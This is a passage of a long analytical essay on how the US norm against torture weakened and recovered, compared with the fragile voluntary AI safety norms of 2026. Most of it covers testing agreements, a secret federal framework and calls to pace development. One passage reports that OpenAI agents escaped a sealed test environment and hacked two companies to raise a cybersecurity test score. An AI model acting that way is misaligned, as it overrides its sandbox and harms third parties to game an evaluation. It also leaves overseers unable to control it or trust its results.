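The Convention against Torture also prohibits sending anyone to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing they would be in danger of torture. American practice has moved away from this rule since 2025, through deportation rather than interrogation. In March 2025 the second Trump administration sent more than 250 men, mostly Venezuelans, to a maximum-security prison in El Salvador. Human Rights Watch and the Salvadoran group Cristosal interviewed former prisoners and concluded in November that guards had tortured them.

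A federal judge in Massachusetts ordered the government to give people a chance to say that they feared torture before deporting them to a country other than their own. The Supreme Court suspended that order in June 2025 while the case continued. In July the immigration service told its officers that they could deport people to such countries with as little as six hours' notice in urgent cases, or with no notice if the State Department had accepted the receiving country's assurances of safety. The Clinton administration had relied on similar assurances for its renditions.

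Obama's order and the 2015 statute do not protect these deportees, because both cover only prisoners held in armed conflicts. The treaty duty covers everyone, but a deportee can enforce it only by raising the danger before the flight leaves, which is why the dispute over a few hours' notice matters.

### Which safeguards did the work?

Most of the resistance came too late for most of the CIA's prisoners. Before *Hamdan*, interrogators had already used the techniques on all but one of the known victims. The agency took in only six new prisoners after 2004, so the programme was shrinking before the courts or a new president acted.

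Doubt about its legal protection had slowed the CIA earlier. It suspended the techniques in 2004 and again after the Detainee Treatment Act passed, each time waiting for lawyers or politicians to reassure it. Mora's threat to sign a memo relied on the same fear of prosecution, and *Hamdan* had its effect through that fear too. Prosecutors never charged the officials, but the prospect of prosecution still influenced them. It did so only while the legal advice was in doubt, and the administration could usually obtain new advice.

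Their professional ethos kept FBI agents and naval investigators from taking part in coercive interrogations, and led them to make the complaints and records that later inquiries used. It could not stop the CIA, which had different habits and ran its own prisons. Publicity brought the evidence to people who could act on it, though public anger also gave officials a reason to seek immunity.

The decisive break with the CIA programme came with the change of government. Bush had vetoed the limits that Obama ordered ten months later, and there is little sign that the agency would otherwise have given up its authority. Obama's successor could have revoked the order just as quickly, but by 2017 Congress had written the order's central rule into statute. The statute gave officials a fixed list of permitted methods, which left them much less room to argue over how much pain counts as torture.

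## Can an established norm die, and by what steps?

By the end of 2015, American law again limited every agency that questioned wartime prisoners to a published list of methods. Scholars disagree about how to describe the years before that, though they often agree about what the CIA and its lawyers did. Some argue that the norm against torture died inside the US government and later revived, while others argue that it stayed alive even as officials broke it.

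### Revisionists in office

McKeown reversed Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle to describe how a norm dies. The process starts when norm revisionists in office use speeches and policy to present torture as a necessary weapon. If they succeed, a cascade follows in which more and more people find torture acceptable, until the norm against it reaches a crisis of legitimacy, in which people no longer agree that it is right. In 2007 he thought the United States was in such a crisis. Most of the world still accepted the norm, but he warned that further torture by liberal states might spread the crisis abroad.

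He developed the argument in a 2009 article, which Duck of Minerva quotes, by comparing the Bush administration's tactics with the campaign to ban land mines. The campaigners had persuaded people to see a military weapon as a humanitarian problem, while the administration turned a humanitarian question into one of security.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who wrote the post, liked the idea but doubted the evidence. She thought McKeown relied too heavily on the American public's apathy, when the strength of a norm among states depends on how other states react. She also questioned his view that a norm suffers most when a country with moral authority breaks it, because the country might lose its authority while the norm stays intact. Schmidt and Sikkink's later research on other governments, none of which openly defended torture, mostly supports her. *Strengthening the norm against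 torture* (2016) goes further and argues that the American violations made the international norm stronger.

The order of events is also a problem for McKeown's model. A reversed life cycle should begin with persuasion, and practice should change as more people are persuaded. But the CIA was using the methods by August 2002, Bush did not publicly defend the programme until 2006, and polls first showed a majority for torture in 2009. McKeown's cascade describes how American opinion changed after the policy became known, but it doesn't explain how a few officials adopted the policy in secret.

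### Four transitions in how officials deliberate

In *How Norms Die*, Kutz concentrates on what officials think about when they make decisions. A norm is strongest when it keeps an option from occurring to anyone. It is weaker when people consider the option but count its wrongness against it, and only "weakly present" when someone mentions the norm but gives it no weight. Kutz borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a business person discusses having a competitor assassinated and then adds that it would be wrong. Someone who has to add that is not really guided by the norm against murder.

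A dying norm moves down this scale, and Kutz lists four transitions that mark the decline in policy. The American record contains the first three:

1. Options that people had excluded enter the discussion. CIA lawyers were writing about a defence for officers who tortured by 26 November 2001.
2. Categorical language gives way to weighing. The lawyers' draft set torture against thousands of lives, and Jay Bybee's opinion of August 2002 did the same at greater length.
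3. The norm and its enforcement become obstacles to avoid. In 2002 a CIA lawyer drafted a request for a promise not to prosecute.
4. Even the rhetoric disappears. This did not happen, since Bush was still saying in 2006 that the United States does not torture.

The November 2001 draft shows the first three transitions at once. It raised the option of torture, justified it by the lives it might save, and explored ways around the law. Kutz acknowledges that the path is not always uniform and that some steps may be missing or invisible. His transitions are therefore more useful as signs of decline than as a timetable, because one may not come early enough to warn of the next.

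Kutz blames the norm's defeat on a "utilitarianism of fear" rather than on fear alone, which is constant in war. Officials, he argues, stopped choosing among the options that principle allowed and began comparing every option by the American lives it might save. If the imagined disaster is large enough, this reasoning can justify almost anything. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that kills ten million people counts as ten expected deaths, which could seem to outweigh the suffering of one prisoner.

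The norm may never have changed if officials had always understood it to contain an unspoken exception for extreme threats, which the attacks of 11 September triggered. Kutz replies to this objection that the law had no exceptions, that military and FBI training presented the ban as absolute, and that nobody had publicly described it as something a government could suspend. This is good evidence of how interrogators understood the norm, but weaker evidence of how senior officials did. Kutz concedes that some policymakers doubtless did think they could suspend it in an emergency, and they would have had little reason to say so publicly before one arose.

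His account also leaves unclear how much the norm itself restrained people before 2001. He lists fear of prosecution among the reasons the ban held in that period, and says it seems to have been very effective. But he also says that people who obey only to avoid a penalty comply with a norm without being guided by it. Some of the restraint of the 1990s may therefore have been ordinary deterrence, which would weaken once government lawyers offered protection. The best evidence that the norm guided anyone comes from after the attacks, when naval investigators said they would refuse to take part even if ordered to.

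### Do professionals protect norms from voters?

Kutz concludes that democracies are good at adopting humanitarian norms because they respond to public campaigns, but that the same responsiveness puts those norms at risk when the public panics. He argues that the norms survive best among professionals who are fairly insulated from politics and feel bound to act consistently over time. Civilian leaders answer to voters and lack the soldier's sense of honour, so in a crisis they push these professionals aside. He compares the problem to central banking, where governments shield some decisions from political pressure, and suggests designing institutions that keep such professionals prominent in security policy.

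The resistance inside the government supports the claim about professionals. FBI agents, naval investigators and military lawyers objected early, and civilians overruled or bypassed them. But the CIA, which adopted the methods, was also a professional body, and it was more insulated from the public than the FBI. Insulation protects whatever values a profession already has, and in 2001 the CIA had no established tradition of interrogating without coercion.

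The evidence for democratic panic is weaker. The methods were secret, and most Americans did not yet favour torture. Drawing on the journalist Jane Mayer, he describes panic among political leaders, who feared another attack, being blamed for it, and being targets themselves. They may have been anticipating what voters would do after a second attack, but that would connect the policy to democracy only indirectly. Elected politicians also restored the ban, in 2009 and 2015, when the public was if anything more favourable to torture than before.

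In his 2014 reply to *How Norms Die*, Eric Posner objected to its argument about democracy. He wrote that authoritarian governments routinely torture their domestic opponents, while democracies hardly ever do. He thinks both kinds of government care little about people beyond their borders. This doesn't quite answer Kutz, who agrees that democracies are better at adopting such norms but worries about whether they keep them under stress. But Posner does identify a gap in Kutz's theory, which leaves out the fact that nearly all the prisoners were foreigners and had no votes.

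### When does a challenge succeed?

Most rules survive even though many officials dislike them. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) uses six case studies to work out when a challenge succeeds. The challengers must be stronger than the norm's defenders. If they are, the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. A precise norm leaves little room for reinterpretation, so when its surroundings change, challengers have to abolish it to get what they want. A vague norm in stable surroundings is likely to survive with a narrower scope.

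The torture ban is precise about exceptions but vague about how much pain counts as severe. As the theory would suggest, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) focused on this question of severity in its secret opinion approving waterboarding.

Panke and Petersohn's other conditions fit less well. They find that states frequently use negotiation to challenge norms that belong to an international regime, yet the United States never asked the other parties to amend the Convention against Torture. It is also hard to judge which side was stronger. The challengers dominated in Washington from 2002, but the United States, the world's most powerful country, failed to win over other governments. Inferring from that failure that the defenders were stronger would be circular, because it would define strength as winning.

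Deitelhoff and Zimmermann look at what the challengers say. They worry about disputes over a norm's validity, and also about disputes that never end, because people can no longer tell what the norm requires or recognize a violation. But they think argument over application can clarify a norm, so they reject McKeown's view that norms "will always lose some salience just in virtue of being publicly challenged". The torture case supports Deitelhoff and Zimmermann on this point. Public argument after 2004 led to the Committee against Torture's guidance and to the American statute of 2015, both of which made the prohibition clearer.

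García Iommi redefines an internalized norm as one with formal validity, social recognition and cultural validation. Roughly, this means that the law contains it, the group acknowledges it, and people accept it in light of their own background and experience. Such a norm can survive argument and violations. The regression stage she adds to the life cycle begins when a norm becomes obsolete, changes or gives way to another. One advantage of her definition is that the torture ban can count as internalized in 2000 even though many governments broke it. But we can then learn little from violations alone, and researchers need evidence of what people believed, which is scarce when a policy is secret.

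### The ban on assassination

The United States also had a ban on assassination, and its history after 2001 was very different. In the mid-1970s a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro. President Gerald Ford then prohibited "political assassination" in an executive order of February 1976. Kutz believes officials internalized this ban. As late as July 2001, the American ambassador to Israel publicly condemned Israel's targeted killings as extrajudicial. The next year the United States used a drone to kill an al-Qaeda suspect in Yemen. Kutz cites an estimate that it had carried out roughly 390 strikes in Pakistan by 2014.

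Trenta (2021), in *Death by Reinterpretation*, argues from archives and interviews that the ban had lost most of its force long before the attacks. The Church committee had wanted a statute with clear criteria that also covered killings by proxies. The Ford White House headed this off with an order that did not define assassination, and deliberately left it vague so as not to constrain later presidents. Ronald Reagan kept the ban in his own order of December 1981, although a member of the National Security Council staff had written beside it in a draft that Reagan "doesn't have to say this". Reagan's officials then reinterpreted it whenever it got in the way:

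| Episode | What happened | How officials explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua, 1984 | A CIA manual told rebels how to "neutralize" selected judges and police officials. | The agency had too little control over the manual to have violated the ban intentionally. |
| Lebanon, 1984–85 | The CIA trained Lebanese teams to attack terrorists. One car bomb missed its target, a Shia cleric, and killed eighty civilians. | The ban did not cover counterterrorism, and it protected only heads of state. |
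| Afghanistan, from 1985 | The CIA supplied sniper rifles to fighters who could use them on Soviet generals. | They were hunting rifles, and what the fighters hunted was their own decision. |
| Libya, April 1986 | American aircraft bombed the compound where Muammar Gaddafi, the head of state, lived. | It was self-defence, and a leader has no immunity when he is at a military target. |

Officials dropped the Lebanon explanation when they justified the Libya raid, because Gaddafi was exactly the kind of person the ban was still supposed to protect. Planners had delayed the raid to get newer information on where he was. The White House also prepared a statement that would have called his death "a fortuitous by-product" of self-defence.

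Trenta calls most of this meaning contestation. Officials accept that a norm is valid and that it applies, but redefine the act it forbids until their own conduct falls outside it. Trenta puts the torture memos in the same category. The category fits the waterboarding opinion better than it fits Bybee's claim that the president could override the torture statute. Reagan's officials and Bybee both argued that an act was a violation only if it was done with a very narrow kind of intent.

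The same evidence can support opposite conclusions. Kutz takes the Reagan administration's worry about how to present the Libyan raid as a sign that the ban mattered. Trenta sees the same worry as lip service, which makes it easier to keep doing what the norm forbids. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that even insincere disputes about how a norm applies help it, because such disputes draw other people into defending it. Carpenter wondered whether activists should stop pressing governments to clarify their policies on killing suspects, if an open claim does more harm than a denial.

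Whether lip service to a norm helps probably depends on who can hear it and respond. When the White House told the Senate or the public that it did not torture, journalists, judges and foreign governments could hold it to that claim. But much of the argument over assassination took place inside the executive branch, and Congress rarely objected when it heard about it. Trenta therefore offers strong evidence of how far officials had stretched the ban by 1986, but less conclusive evidence that the ban had stopped restraining anyone. Some CIA officials objected throughout, and the Clinton administration remained reluctant to use assassination, though Trenta attributes this mainly to concerns other than the ban, such as the risk of killing civilians.

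Barack Obama restored the limits on interrogation in 2009 but greatly expanded drone strikes, so the norms against torture and assassination fared differently under the same president and against the same enemy. Kutz identifies several differences that could explain this. A criminal statute and a treaty prohibited torture, while an executive order prohibited assassination and carried no criminal penalty. Military professionals fought the torture policy but showed few signs of resisting drones. The strikes also had clearer security benefits, at least before counting the hostility they caused. Two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered most.

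*Normative Transformations and Prohibitions* suggests watching which practices become a routine part of a job, whether or not any single norm is at issue. An action can become routine when people redefine it so that different conventions apply, as when they classify a killing as an act of war instead of an assassination. Drone strikes became ordinary work for the CIA and the Air Force, but coercive interrogation never did. Contractors ran most of it, the CIA kept suspending it, and it ended within seven years.

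### The case against death

Percy and Sandholtz think scholars have been too quick to declare norms dead. They re-examine four that others had called dead or dying: the norms against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the one requiring states to declare war. By "die" they mean "cease to exist in any form", and none of the four has done that. Instead, norms become obsolete, are replaced or are modified. A norm disappears completely only when the activity it governs also disappears, much as the etiquette of duelling disappeared with duelling.

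Percy and Sandholtz argue that norms recover because other norms surround and support them. The torture ban was supported by the laws on assault and maiming, which John Yoo also had to explain away, and by the rule that a statement must be voluntary, which later kept some former CIA prisoners' confessions out of court. Percy and Sandholtz also recommend taking a long view, because a norm that seems to be declining may reappear in a modified form. Kutz and McKeown wrote while the outcome was still uncertain, though Kutz acknowledged that Obama had arguably revived the norm.

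In his reply, Posner doubts that much of a norm against torture existed in the first place. He argues that before 2001 the United States faced no threat that seemed to call for torture, so nobody proposed it, and anyone who had would have looked like a sadist. In his view, reciprocity keeps the laws of war in place. Great powers restrain themselves in limited wars because they expect peace to return and want the enemy to show the same restraint. They abandon that restraint when they believe they are fighting to the death or when the enemy ignores the rules, and both conditions held in the conflict with al-Qaeda. Posner compares "terrorist" to the nineteenth-century word "savage", which European powers used for people they thought their humanitarian rules did not cover.

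Reciprocity explains why the Bush administration found it easy to deny al-Qaeda the protection of the Geneva Conventions, and Kutz includes it among his reasons why the ban held before 2001. But it does not explain why the FBI refused to use the methods on the same enemy. It also does not easily explain the ban's restoration, because al-Qaeda had not started to obey the laws of war by 2009 or 2015. Posner could answer that Americans no longer felt they were fighting for survival. That is plausible, but the theory would then depend on how threatened leaders feel, which is close to what Kutz says.

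### The accounts applied to torture

The verdicts below come from applying each account's test to the whole record, including events after some of the authors wrote.

| Account | Test | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKeown | Do revisionists in office start a cascade that ends in a crisis of legitimacy? | Officials promoted the methods, and public support grew after the policy was in place. No government abroad openly followed. | Regress in American opinion, but no international cascade |
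| Kutz | How many of the four transitions have happened? | Three had begun by November 2001. Officials never stopped endorsing the ban in public. | Close to death among the officials in charge, then revival |
| Panke and Petersohn | Are the challengers stronger, is the norm precise, and are its surroundings stable? | Challengers prevailed in Washington for several years but not abroad. They mainly exploited the vague definition. | Temporary reinterpretation, no abolition |
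| Deitelhoff and Zimmermann | Does the dispute reach the norm's validity, and do people still recognize violations? | OLC secretly defended exceptions. Foreign governments and UN experts still condemned the methods. | Weakened in the United States, stable as an international standard |
| García Iommi | Does the norm keep its formal validity, social recognition and cultural validation? | The treaty and statute stayed in force, but the officials in charge stopped accepting what they required. | Partial regression in one government |
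| Trenta | Have officials redefined the forbidden act until the norm no longer constrains them? | OLC's definition permitted waterboarding. Obama's order and the 2015 statute replaced it with a fixed list of methods. | Hollowed out for the CIA, then largely repaired |
| Percy and Sandholtz | Has the norm ceased to exist in any form? | Treaties, training and court rulings all continued to apply it. | Alive throughout |
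| Posner | Did the norm constrain anyone when a serious threat arose? | It failed to constrain the CIA and the White House, but it did constrain the FBI and naval investigators. | Weaker than Kutz thought, but real |

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Kutz and Posner disagree about how much the torture ban restrained American leaders before 2001. Records of officials privately considering torture in the 1980s or 1990s and rejecting it as wrong would support Kutz, while records of officials assuming they could use it in an emergency would support Posner. The known evidence falls between the two, and the Clinton administration's renditions are evidence for both views. Trenta's work shows how much private records can matter, since the assassination ban looks far stronger in the Reagan administration's public statements than in its internal papers.

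Kutz's disagreement with Percy and Sandholtz is mostly about what it means for a norm to die. The same documents are compatible with three answers to whether the torture ban was dead on the day in August 2002 when the CIA received approval to waterboard Abu Zubaydah. If a norm is dead once it stops guiding the people who make policy, the ban was dead or nearly so in that small group. If the norm must also disappear from their justifications, the ban was alive, because they had gone to great trouble to obtain an opinion saying that they were not torturing anyone. If the norm must cease to exist everywhere, the ban was never in danger.

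The overlap is especially clear in García Iommi's model, in which a norm can regress by becoming obsolete, changing or giving way to another. Percy and Sandholtz offer these same processes as alternatives to norm death. All three scholars could agree about what had happened to a norm, while García Iommi described it as a stage of decline and Percy and Sandholtz described it as resilience.

The choice of definition still matters because it determines what people watch for. Under Percy and Sandholtz's definition, a few bad years aren't enough to declare a norm dead, and the recovery of the torture ban shows why that is useful. But the definition also lets a norm count as alive while it protects almost nobody. The ban on assassination was still in Reagan's executive order when Trenta wrote in 2021, decades after officials had worked out how to kill people without violating it. Anyone who wants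 to know whether a norm will restrain a government in the next emergency will get a better warning from Kutz's first three transitions than from the norm's disappearance. In the torture case, those transitions were visible in CIA documents eight months before the first waterboarding.

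## How is AI being presented as a national-security emergency, and which safety norms are exposed?

Treaties, a criminal statute and years of military training supported the torture ban when American officials began to reconsider it. AI safety norms, such as the expectation that outsiders test powerful models before release, have much weaker support. In the United States, most depend on companies choosing to follow them.

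During 2026, American officials increasingly treated the most capable AI models as a security matter. Some wanted to speed up development for that reason, and others wanted more control over it.

### What the norms rest on

| Norm | What it rests on in late 2026 | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders test powerful models before release | In the United States, voluntary agreements with the government and public promises | The company or the White House |
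| Developers publish the conditions under which they would pause | Company policy | The company |
| Developers disclose risks and serious incidents | Law in three American states and the European Union, but no federal law | Legislatures, including Congress if it overrode the states |
| People keep control of dangerous uses, such as weapons | Mostly company policy and contracts with customers | Either party, by changing or leaving the contract |

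Disclosure has the firmest legal basis. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Their effect depends partly on how officials carry them out, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines for California. The European Union requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, whereas the US Congress has not even defined what counts as an incident.

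Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had written agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that let it evaluate models before and after release. The Biden administration had created the centre as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. The department also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match President Trump's AI plan. A new administration can therefore change what the testers look for without abolishing the tests.

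In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend), accept independent audits, and have a board committee review the company's controls. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

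The norm of human control depends most on individual companies' terms. Anthropic, for example, refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

### Two claims about the threat

One security claim is that a rival, usually China, must not get ahead in AI. The other is that AI itself endangers the country or humanity, because people could use it in attacks or its developers could lose control of it. Both claims can justify extraordinary measures, but they put pressure on different norms. An official who mainly fears losing to China will see testing as a delay, while one who mainly fears what a model can do will want the testing but may also want to keep the results secret.

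In May, Trump said he had postponed an executive order on AI because the United States was leading China and he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", CBS News reported. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was worried about the "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and said the companies had a duty to be careful.

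Many people hold both views. After the September White House meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that everyone had to work together to win the AI race "and win safely". His statement leaves open what a company should do when a safety measure would make it lose the lead.

### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

In a 2023 study, the political scientist Nathan Sears examined ten cases of how great powers dealt with threats to humanity as a whole, including the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and AI. According to Sears, leaders who present such a threat as a danger to the nation tend to seek protection in military strength and deterrence, while those who present it as a danger to humanity are more likely to consider cooperation, mutual restraint and limits on what each state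 may do. He called the second approach macrosecuritization and found that it tended to fail when the national framing prevailed.

In 2024 the researcher Gideon Futerman used this contrast to criticize *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay published that year by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But he also saw the lead as a safety measure, because a country one or two years ahead, unlike one only a month or two ahead, would have time to spend an extra six months making its systems safe.

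Futerman objected that Aschenbrenner presented a race as inevitable when he was helping to start one. If officials in Washington believe that China is racing, they will speed up, and officials in Beijing will then have good reason to do the same. Futerman also thought Aschenbrenner had dismissed a pause too quickly and was too pessimistic about international cooperation.

One reader agreed that Aschenbrenner had not shown that a national race was the only option, but objected that this did not make cooperation the better choice. Another saw no realistic alternative to working with national-security officials, because AI safety faced so much political opposition. Futerman replied that a poor chance of global cooperation does not make a national race safe, and that other kinds of AI governance were still possible.

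A third objection was to Futerman's claim that national framing was dangerous by definition because it led to the failure of macrosecuritization. The definition of that failure already included failing to deal with the threat, and he accepted that he had worded the point badly. The claim that national framing *causes* the failure needs evidence, and Sears's cases cannot easily settle it. Nuclear weapons gave countries a military advantage, while the ozone-damaging chemicals that governments agreed in 1987 to phase out did not. Rivalry may therefore have produced both the national framing and the failure to cooperate.

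The disagreement with Aschenbrenner also depends on how long it would take to make superintelligent systems safe. He thought researchers could probably do it, perhaps within months, if they had the time. If he is right, a lead is very valuable. But if the work takes many years, a lead of one or two years will not be enough, and the race will have used up time that an agreement might have saved.

### Does the language of safety lower military standards?

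In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations use an alleged arms race and speculative "existential" risks to justify putting AI into military systems that would fail older safety standards.

Khlaaf and Myers West start from Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped develop nuclear power. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. A figure like this is a risk threshold, a level above which somebody has to act. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should measure the risk, while the public and its representatives decided how much of it to accept. He held this view during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union,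 so they see no reason why competition with China should rule out his approach now.

No government has set a comparable threshold for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers have filled the gap with their own judgments, a practice the two call "safety revisionism". In established safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have kept terms like this but loosened their meaning, so a system can appear to meet a standard when it doesn't. They expect this to weaken national security, because adversaries could exploit unreliable systems built into weapons and infrastructure.

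Their argument is strongest on thresholds, because nobody can fail a test without an agreed passing standard. Starr's method is harder to apply to general-purpose AI, because the number of deaths a model might cause depends on what people use it for. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably answer that the military should then specify the use first.

They are less convincing when they treat AI safety advocates as allies of rapid military adoption. Many people who warned about catastrophic risk in 2026 asked for slower development and mandatory standards. The word "speculative" also fits one kind of risk, loss of control, less well than it once did. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that some of its agents had broken out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. The incident,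 described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), was a real loss of control, though far from a threat to human survival.

### From Mythos to a secret framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find ways to exploit flaws in software, and gave it only to selected organizations. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, arranged to meet Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, about the model, according to PBS News' *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026). By early May the administration was considering government clearance for new models. Axios called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier policy of fast innovation without guardrails.

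The change was smaller than it first looked. The draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump rejected the draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

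On 2 June he signed a weaker version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It set up the following process:

1. Security agencies develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
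3. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developers together choose partners to receive early access, so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order also states that nothing in this process authorizes requiring a licence or clearance to release a model. BGR considered the voluntary approach a workable starting point. Michael thought the companies had all agreed that it was sensible to let the government examine their models.

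Also in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national-security grounds, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The government required Anthropic to restrict who could use these models but left testing them voluntary.

Public disclosure was the norm that weakened most. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the order, according to unnamed sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Those reports had also served a security purpose. That month, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praised the centre for publishing comparisons of Chinese and American models and research on security vulnerabilities.

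The White House then decided not to publish the testing framework. It showed the finished document to selected companies on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that firms without an invitation did not know what it contained. Attendees could not scan or photograph it, so even those companies were working largely from memory.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported leaked details of the framework on the day of the meetings. It applied only to closed models, which developers do not release for others to download and modify. A covered model had to have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but the framework did not clearly define either condition. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. Reviewing models at that stage would not have helped with the OpenAI breach, which happened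 during the company's own testing.

A follow-up in September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), found that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. State laws did not cover the Hugging Face incident either. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that members of Congress had criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the still-secret framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Companies had received a draft and sent back changes.

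There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a hospital's computers could help someone do it, and companies won't share unreleased models if competitors can learn about them. But those reasons do not justify the government hiding the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing trusted partners. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has avoided a test it should have taken.

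The centre's independence has also come into question. By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### Security arguments for slowing down

Fear about security has also produced the strongest demands for new rules. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, including those of senior executives. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As thezvi points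 out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

Their reason was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. For example, suppose two companies each choose whether to pause or race. The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is for the first company.

| | The other company pauses | The other company races |
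|---|---|---|
| **The first company pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **The first company races** | 4 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

Now suppose that racing is dangerous even for the winner, so that racing while the other company pauses is worth 2 instead of 4. Each company then prefers to pause if it is confident that the other will, and to race if it is not. Persuading companies that AI is dangerous can therefore change what they want to do, but they still need a way to check on one another. The tools the letter's signers requested would help them do that. The tools would help less if leaders cared only about beating a rival, because they would still be tempted to race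 even when the rival had stopped.

The same problem affects a company's promise to pause on its own. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited that decision in November when it organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A company that pauses alone may lose customers and influence to less careful competitors, but a promise to pause only if competitors do gives the public no protection if they don't.

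Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast development, said after the July breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI had paused its training because of the incident. According to a New York Times report cited by Duball, the company had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed replacing voluntary restraint with law. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how governments oversee it. His proposals for leading developers include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause, but would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

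Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said it had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. These steps show that a company can still slow down by itself, but they do not replace the commitments Anthropic dropped. A published condition lets outsiders judge when a company should have stopped, whereas Anthropic chose the timing of this delay itself. The delay may also achieve little, since the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

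*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly response to Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. The concern is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new company can, and a rule that slows everyone may protect whoever is ahead. How serious this is would depend on where lawmakers set the threshold for coverage. Rules that apply only to the few companies training the most powerful models would do little to keep small firms out of the market, though they could still discourage a firm from trying to catch up.

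Trump's worry about China is harder to answer. American law cannot slow a Chinese laboratory, and an international agreement would need inspections that both governments trusted. Supporters of pacing can reply that the letter asks the government to develop those tools, and that stolen or uncontrollable American models would not give the United States a useful lead. But until such inspections exist, officials who prioritize the race with China have a reason to reject mandatory delays.

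Sacks's objection also applies to the arrangement the administration chose. Companies helped edit the testing framework in private, join it voluntarily, and face no announced penalty for breaking the September commitments. If companies wrote self-serving terms into a public bill, their competitors and members of Congress could at least read them and object.

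## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic do to limits on military AI?

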